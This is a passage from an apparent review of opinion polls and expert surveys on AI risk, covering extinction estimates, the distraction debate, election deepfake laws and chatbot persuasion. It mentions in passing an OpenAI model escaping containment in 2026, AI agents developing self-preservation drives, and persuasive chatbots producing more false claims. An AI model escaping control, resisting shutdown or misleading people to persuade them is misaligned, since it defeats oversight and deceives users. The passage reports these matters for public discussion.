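Benefit therefore counts about three times as much as risk for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. If two experts see the same benefit in AI but one rates the risk 50 points higher, the equation predicts that expert will feel about 10 points less positive. For two members of the public, the predicted gap is about 18 points. The equations compare people with one another, so they don't show how anyone would react to new evidence.

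The public dislikes AI more than experts do because the two groups differ on how large its risks and benefits are. Putting the public's average risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) into the *experts'* equation gives about −20, almost exactly the public's real score of −19.7. This counts against the explanation Petrova's account leans towards, that the public gives more weight to risk. If the gap does come from different views of the risks and benefits, teaching the public to weigh risks as an AI researcher does would barely change its average opinion, while convincing it that AI was safer or more useful would change it.

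### American opinion in autumn 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026, after a round of public warnings about AI agents escaping human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the German ratings of criminal misuse and the Delphi panel's most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

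Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

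In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The pollsters also asked which dangers carried a high risk.

| Danger | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
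| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking also ranks first in this poll, roughly where the Delphi panel would put it. Jobs come second, ahead of inequality, as they did in Imagining the Digital Future's survey of the public. The poll didn't list the concentration of power, the Delphi panel's second most common choice, so it can't show how the public would rank that danger.

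Americans' views of AI's risks now differ considerably by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The divide is recent. In 2023, about as many liberals as conservatives worried that AI might end humanity (42% and 45%). By the time of YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

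Some of the public's doubt about whether the government can regulate AI probably has more to do with who is in office than with AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that it could (70% vs. 54%). By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Democrats were the more doubtful party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

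Concern about AI has also changed differently across age groups. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in 2023. But over those three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

### What the wording changes

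The share of Americans with a positive view of AI in 2026 was anywhere from 9% to 50%, depending on the question.

| Poll | What it asked | Positive | Neither, or no opinion | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | – | 57% |
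| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for you personally | 50% | – | 49% |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five such surveys for Our World in Data and found that negative views of AI in general, or of its effect on society, outnumbered positive ones in all five. Americans were evenly split, however, when ABC News and its partners asked about AI's effect on them personally. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Gallup also offered a middle answer and also found only 9% positive. When pollsters leave out the middle answer, a fair number of the people who would have chosen it pick the positive one instead. The negative share changes much less, from 52% to 57% in the first three rows.

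Wording matters even more for extinction. Within about two weeks of each other, Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned about human survival and the ABC poll found 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be right, because Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person might be somewhat concerned about a 1% chance of that without calling it a high risk. The 38% who were *very* concerned are much closer to the ABC figure. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is fair only if "a risk" includes a very small one. Politicians can quote the Quinnipiac poll to show that voters fear extinction, or play that fear down by pointing out that extinction came last in the ABC poll.

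Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. Roser used only surveys that recruited at random, which ruled out opt-in panels that anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its party figures deserve a little less trust than the others, although AP-NORC and the ABC poll also found Democrats more worried than Republicans.

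### Opinion outside the United States

People in many other countries share Americans' worry about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a Pew survey of 37 countries published in September, found a mixture of concern and excitement about AI in general, but pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. In Britain, worry about AI has been growing, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings about the technology. Neither survey included a matching group of experts.

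### How old the expert figures are

The experts in the three main comparisons gave their answers between early 2023 and October 2024, about two to three and a half years before the autumn 2026 polls. Nobody has directly measured the current gap between experts and the public. In Pew's newer public data, McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. If the experts' figure had stayed at 39%, the gap would have grown from 25 points to 32. But experts have followed those two years of AI progress more closely than the public, and their views may have changed more. The Delphi panel answered more recently, in late 2025, but its questions were too different from Pew's to show how the gap has changed.

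## Extinction: expert opinion and the charge of distraction

In 2023, heads of government began to ask openly whether AI might end humanity. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

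Critics objected before the summit. In June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Price also notes that the *Washington Post* soon called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

### Why critics call it a distraction

The critics want legislators to spend their limited time on harms that already hurt people, such as biased hiring software and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises their suspicion that the extinction story serves technology companies' interests, presumably because the companies would rather discuss systems they haven't built than the products they sell. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)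 cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into the premises that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as leading politicians to write laws for future AI, and that if it has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. The paper finds the charge largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. This is fair evidence against a simple version of the charge, but a critic could answer that attention to present harms would have grown more if people had talked less about extinction.

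Other critics point to the lack of evidence for the risk of extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) finds no sign of the conditions for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea. Job losses, bias and concentrated computing power are already visible. The paper concludes that people should lower their estimates of the probability of a near-term catastrophe.

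How far they should lower their estimates depends on what the theory of danger predicts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will resist human control once they are capable enough. This theory predicts nothing unusual from weak systems, so decades of uneventful use of weak systems are equally likely whether it is true or false, and the estimate should stay at 10%. Only uneventful years with capable systems are evidence against the theory. The paper also came out in December 2025, about seven months before an OpenAI model escaped containment.

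*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more careful objection. It cites the Bletchley summit, the California bill SB 1047 and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received as evidence of interest, and argues that interest on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument behind it. One of the two main arguments for existential risk is that capable AI systems would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The paper challenges recent versions of that argument and notes that the other, which predicts an intelligence explosion, has also met challenges.

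A flaw in an argument for danger isn't evidence of safety, and Price would put the burden of proof on those who claim AI is safe. Price's principle is that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more unlikely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million. Someone who accepts this principle can find every argument that AI will cause extinction unconvincing and still want a government to investigate the risk.

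### Measures that could serve both

Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes some of those connections, arguing that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse even if nobody ever builds a superhuman system. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The argument resembles Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" path to disaster, and both papers describe mechanisms without estimating how likely they are.

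If the dangers are connected, some remedies may address more than one of them. An outside tester with access to a model can check it for both racial bias and deception. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice as well as an AI agent that escaped from a test. Research into why a model gave a particular answer could help both a rejected loan applicant and a company that suspects its model of deception.

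But many measures address only present harms or only the risks from more advanced systems. An audit of a hiring program does nothing to keep a more advanced system under control, and a limit on the computing power used for training would not remove the deepfake apps already on people's phones. A legislature that wants both measures still has to find time to pass two bills.

### What the London survey counted

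Critics of extinction talk can cite a large University College London survey of AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Those who take extinction seriously can cite another large survey, conducted in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. The results seem to conflict mainly because researchers were asked about their greatest worry in the first survey and about probability in the second.

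O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and got 3,718 free-text answers. They sorted these by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
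| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No single worry dominated the answers. Even malicious use made up only about a tenth of them, so extinction's small share is less striking than it sounds. Bias, a standard example of a present harm, made up only 4.5%.

The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment are all close to existential risk. Those four and existential risk would together make up 12.0% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, if no answer fell into more than one of the five. This grouping is generous, because a researcher who worries about alignment may be thinking of bad medical decisions rather than a takeover. An equally generous grouping of worries about how people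 use AI would be about twice as large, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

The team invited 99,516 people to take the survey. The response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started it, but the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

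Researchers also chose from a list of possible harms taken from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Their top three matched the British public's: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

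### What AI Impacts asked

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for probabilities instead. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each person saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that could outperform people at every task.

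| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because some respondents gave very high figures. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, that range must start between 0% and 5% and end between 19% and 24%. So a quarter of the researchers put the chance at about one in five or higher, and another quarter put it at 5% or less, possibly at zero.

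The table also contains a contradiction. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet researchers who saw the question about control gave higher figures than those who saw the general one. The researchers were assigned their questions at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and warn readers not to treat the answers as reliable guides to the truth.

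The answers also do not show how many researchers had literal extinction in mind. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the figures would be too high. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the team paid respondents to encourage a broad response. The best evidence against this bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on extinction, and their median was also 5%. Grace puts the London survey's response rate at 4% and considers its method weaker.

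People also may not mean 5% when they write it. In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to explain its results, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. That seems right about rounding, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered after seeing a list of rare events.

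### How one researcher can fit both surveys

Ana, a hypothetical AI researcher, is almost certain that AI-made falsehoods will damage elections over the next five years, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity. She would answer "fake news" when the London team asked what worried her most, and 5% when AI Impacts asked for the chance of extinction. If a thousand researchers all shared her views, none would put existential risk first in the London survey, and the median answer in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%.

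Ben, also invented, gives extinction a 1% chance but can't stop thinking about it because it would be far worse than anything else. A thousand Bens would all name existential risk in the London survey, yet their median estimate would be lower than that of the Anas. So neither survey's result can be worked out from the other's.

Real respondents seem to have been more like Ana. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, including deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and the figure for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses was 73%. The surveys therefore largely agree on everyday worries, and AI Impacts found sizeable estimates of extinction risk among researchers who, as a group,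 were more widely concerned about false information.

Ana may have good reasons for her answer. Election falsehoods are an immediate problem, and she might know how to reduce them. But her 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than she would expect from fake news. If a politician asked her which danger deserved more public money, she might well give a different answer from the one she gave the London team.

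### Newer estimates

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question and used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The models' median answer was 10%, and they agreed with one another far more than the researchers surveyed in 2023 had. The models learned from human writing, which may well include reports of the survey, so their answers add little independent evidence.

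Nobody knows how far the 2023 figures have moved since. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys. The median might therefore not have changed since 2023 either, but the respondents answered before AI agents had escaped human control in practice.

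The most recent expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people, or about 800 million, died within five years. The panel answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the experts' median answers.

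| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts ones, because a catastrophe on this scale would leave most people alive, while permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. Still, much of the disagreement about catastrophe could come from differing views on how fast AI will improve, since the same experts gave a figure five times higher for 2100 when the institute told them to assume rapid progress.

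The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, compared with 35% for the public.

Some prominent researchers sounded more alarmed in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a warning made after a colleague resigned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are the opinions of individuals who work on the danger, and the London team complains that a few such voices dominate the debate.

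AI researchers' views may also be changing more broadly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differed, so the two results don't measure the size of any shift.

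### Why experts disagree

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put it below 1%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied what beliefs might lie behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly ten were AI safety researchers.

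The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The "tool" group wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

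Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. One respondent thought the top misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the warnings. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar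 with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than from rejecting it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their views barely changed, whether it was a warning from a leading AI researcher or a news article that never mentioned extinction. The passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

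### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another reason for doubt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work. If they are right, people will have time to notice and correct failures, and governments should make society more resilient instead of planning around a sudden superintelligence.

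O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey fits this view, because researchers mostly worried about what people do with AI. But 51% of them agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the survey didn't define the term. Researchers who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). A researcher can worry most about misuse today and still expect AI to become a very abnormal technology later.

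Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often reply that the danger might arise inside AI companies before most of the economy has adopted the technology. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't slow that process. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher thought it about as likely as not that such a feedback loop could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The OpenAI model's escape in 2026 didn't depend on the pace of adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people discovered the breach and responded to it, as they do with other security failures. The two sides mainly disagree about whether such responses will keep working as the systems improve.

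### Testing whether extinction stories distract

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction charge by experiment. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions to sound like the *New York Times*.

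Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the main effects in points on each scale. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

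| Effect of reading about extinction | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about anything else. In February they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after the correction, and it did not appear again in the larger June experiment.

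Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which stories they had read. They took part more than two years before Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned about human survival, so people's initial views may be different now.

The experiments are good evidence that a few news stories about extinction don't make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. However, the effects in the table come from separate ratings, so participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Legislators and research funders do have to choose, because their time and money are limited. The participants also responded to five short texts in one sitting, whereas the critics are concerned about years of news coverage, lobbying and summits.

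*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, and a legislator might become more worried about extinction, stay just as worried about bias, and still drop a hearing on bias to make room for one on extinction. To detect that, researchers would have to compare how legislatures divided their time before and after an event such as the Bletchley summit or the introduction of bills on superintelligence by some legislators in 2026.

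## Election deepfakes and misinformation

In 2023, while heads of government were starting to talk about human extinction, many members of the US Congress were worrying about the next election. They feared that fake recordings of candidates would mislead voters, and some opened hearings by playing deepfake audio clips, according to *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition. The coalition used an AI model to analyse the topics lawmakers raised at 28 hearings. Democrats were more likely to raise misinformation, discrimination and labour, and Republicans were far more likely to raise competition with China. Early in the year lawmakers also discussed a new federal agency for AI, but by December they were focusing on harms and remedies in particular sectors. This shift may have pleased the coalition, since technology companies would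 probably prefer sector-by-sector rules to a new regulator.

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician hired by a political consultant made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Soon afterwards, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House committee both brought up the calls at a hearing on Congress's own use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes*.

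In May 2023, Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. But in October 2026 there was still no federal law specifically about such ads, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Congress's first deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

### State laws and the courts

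State legislatures acted much faster. Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, and Montana later became the 25th to pass one, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. By July 2026 the total had reached 31, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, which left 29 in effect in August, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

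Most of these laws let campaigns use deepfakes as long as they disclose them. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer, although Axios leaves Oregon off its list of bans. Most of the time-limited laws apply in the 90 days before an election, but Texas's ban covers only the last 30 and Maryland's applies all year. The laws generally cover only fakes that would convince a reasonable person, and they typically exempt satire, news organisations and online platforms. Some states require proof that a person meant to deceive, while others also penalise people who should have known the content was fake.

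The main legal obstacle to regulating election deepfakes in the US is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024 a federal court blocked much of one California law because it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire. A court also struck down another California law, which required social media platforms to block political deepfakes, after Elon Musk's company X challenged it. California and Hawaii are now trying other approaches. In July 2026 Hawaii banned ads that use deepfakes of people without their consent, and in August part of a California law on disclosing AI-generated images of any kind took effect.

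A case in Montana shows why deepfake laws are hard to write. A political committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates for its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates filed complaints under the state's deepfake law, and the committee sued. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and the former Republican legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Montana can still enforce it against everyone else. Watters accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Voters might take an added flag as false evidence about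 a candidate or as a caricature of the candidate's politics, and a law against false evidence can easily restrict caricature too.

### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was making it worse. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared forecasts like this with what happened. They examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether the makers of each case intended to deceive, and estimated how much it would cost to make something similar to the deceptive ones without AI.

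Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis spoke to voters through a clone of his own voice. Making each of the deceptive items without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Hoaxers relied much more on "cheap fakes", which are misleading edits or staged scenes made without AI. These were seven times as common as AI-made content in a catalogue of misinformation about the US election, and in Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that his opponent would not win.

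Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI is not the main cause of political misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, so additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. AI also makes fakes cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

Kapoor and Narayanan's review could include only fakes that somebody had noticed and reported, so it would miss a clip that fooled everyone or circulated only in private messages. They acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, though they point out that another list, which began in September 2023, had only 133. They also counted each fake once, regardless of how many people saw it. Before the elections, they had predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were evaluating their own forecast.

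VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found just 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 European elections, and that they spread mostly among people who already agreed with them. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes. PolitiFact also quoted a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, which is a real harm but a different one from tricking people into changing their votes.

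The robocall was unusual partly because nobody repeated it. A voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and existing rules on automated calls covered the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million.

### AI advertising in 2026

The 2024 evidence is out of date on spending. According to Deck (2026), political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. That implies 2024 spending of no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

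Well-funded American campaigns paid for these deepfakes, though many people had expected them to come from anonymous hoaxers or foreign agents. Solender describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas that showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon. In Georgia, a Republican group ran fake scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments and did not disclose that they were AI-generated, because state law didn't require it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout, political scientists who track the ads, blame the patchwork of state laws (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026).

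The $187 million does not measure spending on forgeries. One ad Solender describes showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children in New York, which was unlikely to mislead any adult. The true number of AI ads is also higher than the count. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies them through news reports, AI disclaimers and the researchers' own checks for AI visuals. All three methods could miss a convincing fake with no disclaimer. The counts also do not show whether the ads changed any votes.

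### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move them towards a set position, and they rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

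| What participants did | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Read a 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 |
| Talked to GPT-4o | 9.0 |
| Read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 |
| Talked to GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Talked to a model using the most persuasive methods combined (estimate) | 15.9 |
| The same, among people who disagreed at the start (estimate) | 26.1 |

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points.

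Tailoring messages to each voter, which politicians often worry about, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Model size mattered less than the training that developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. Ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training also made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's permission.

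The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive methods combined, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. One model that was told to make things up became less accurate but not more persuasive.

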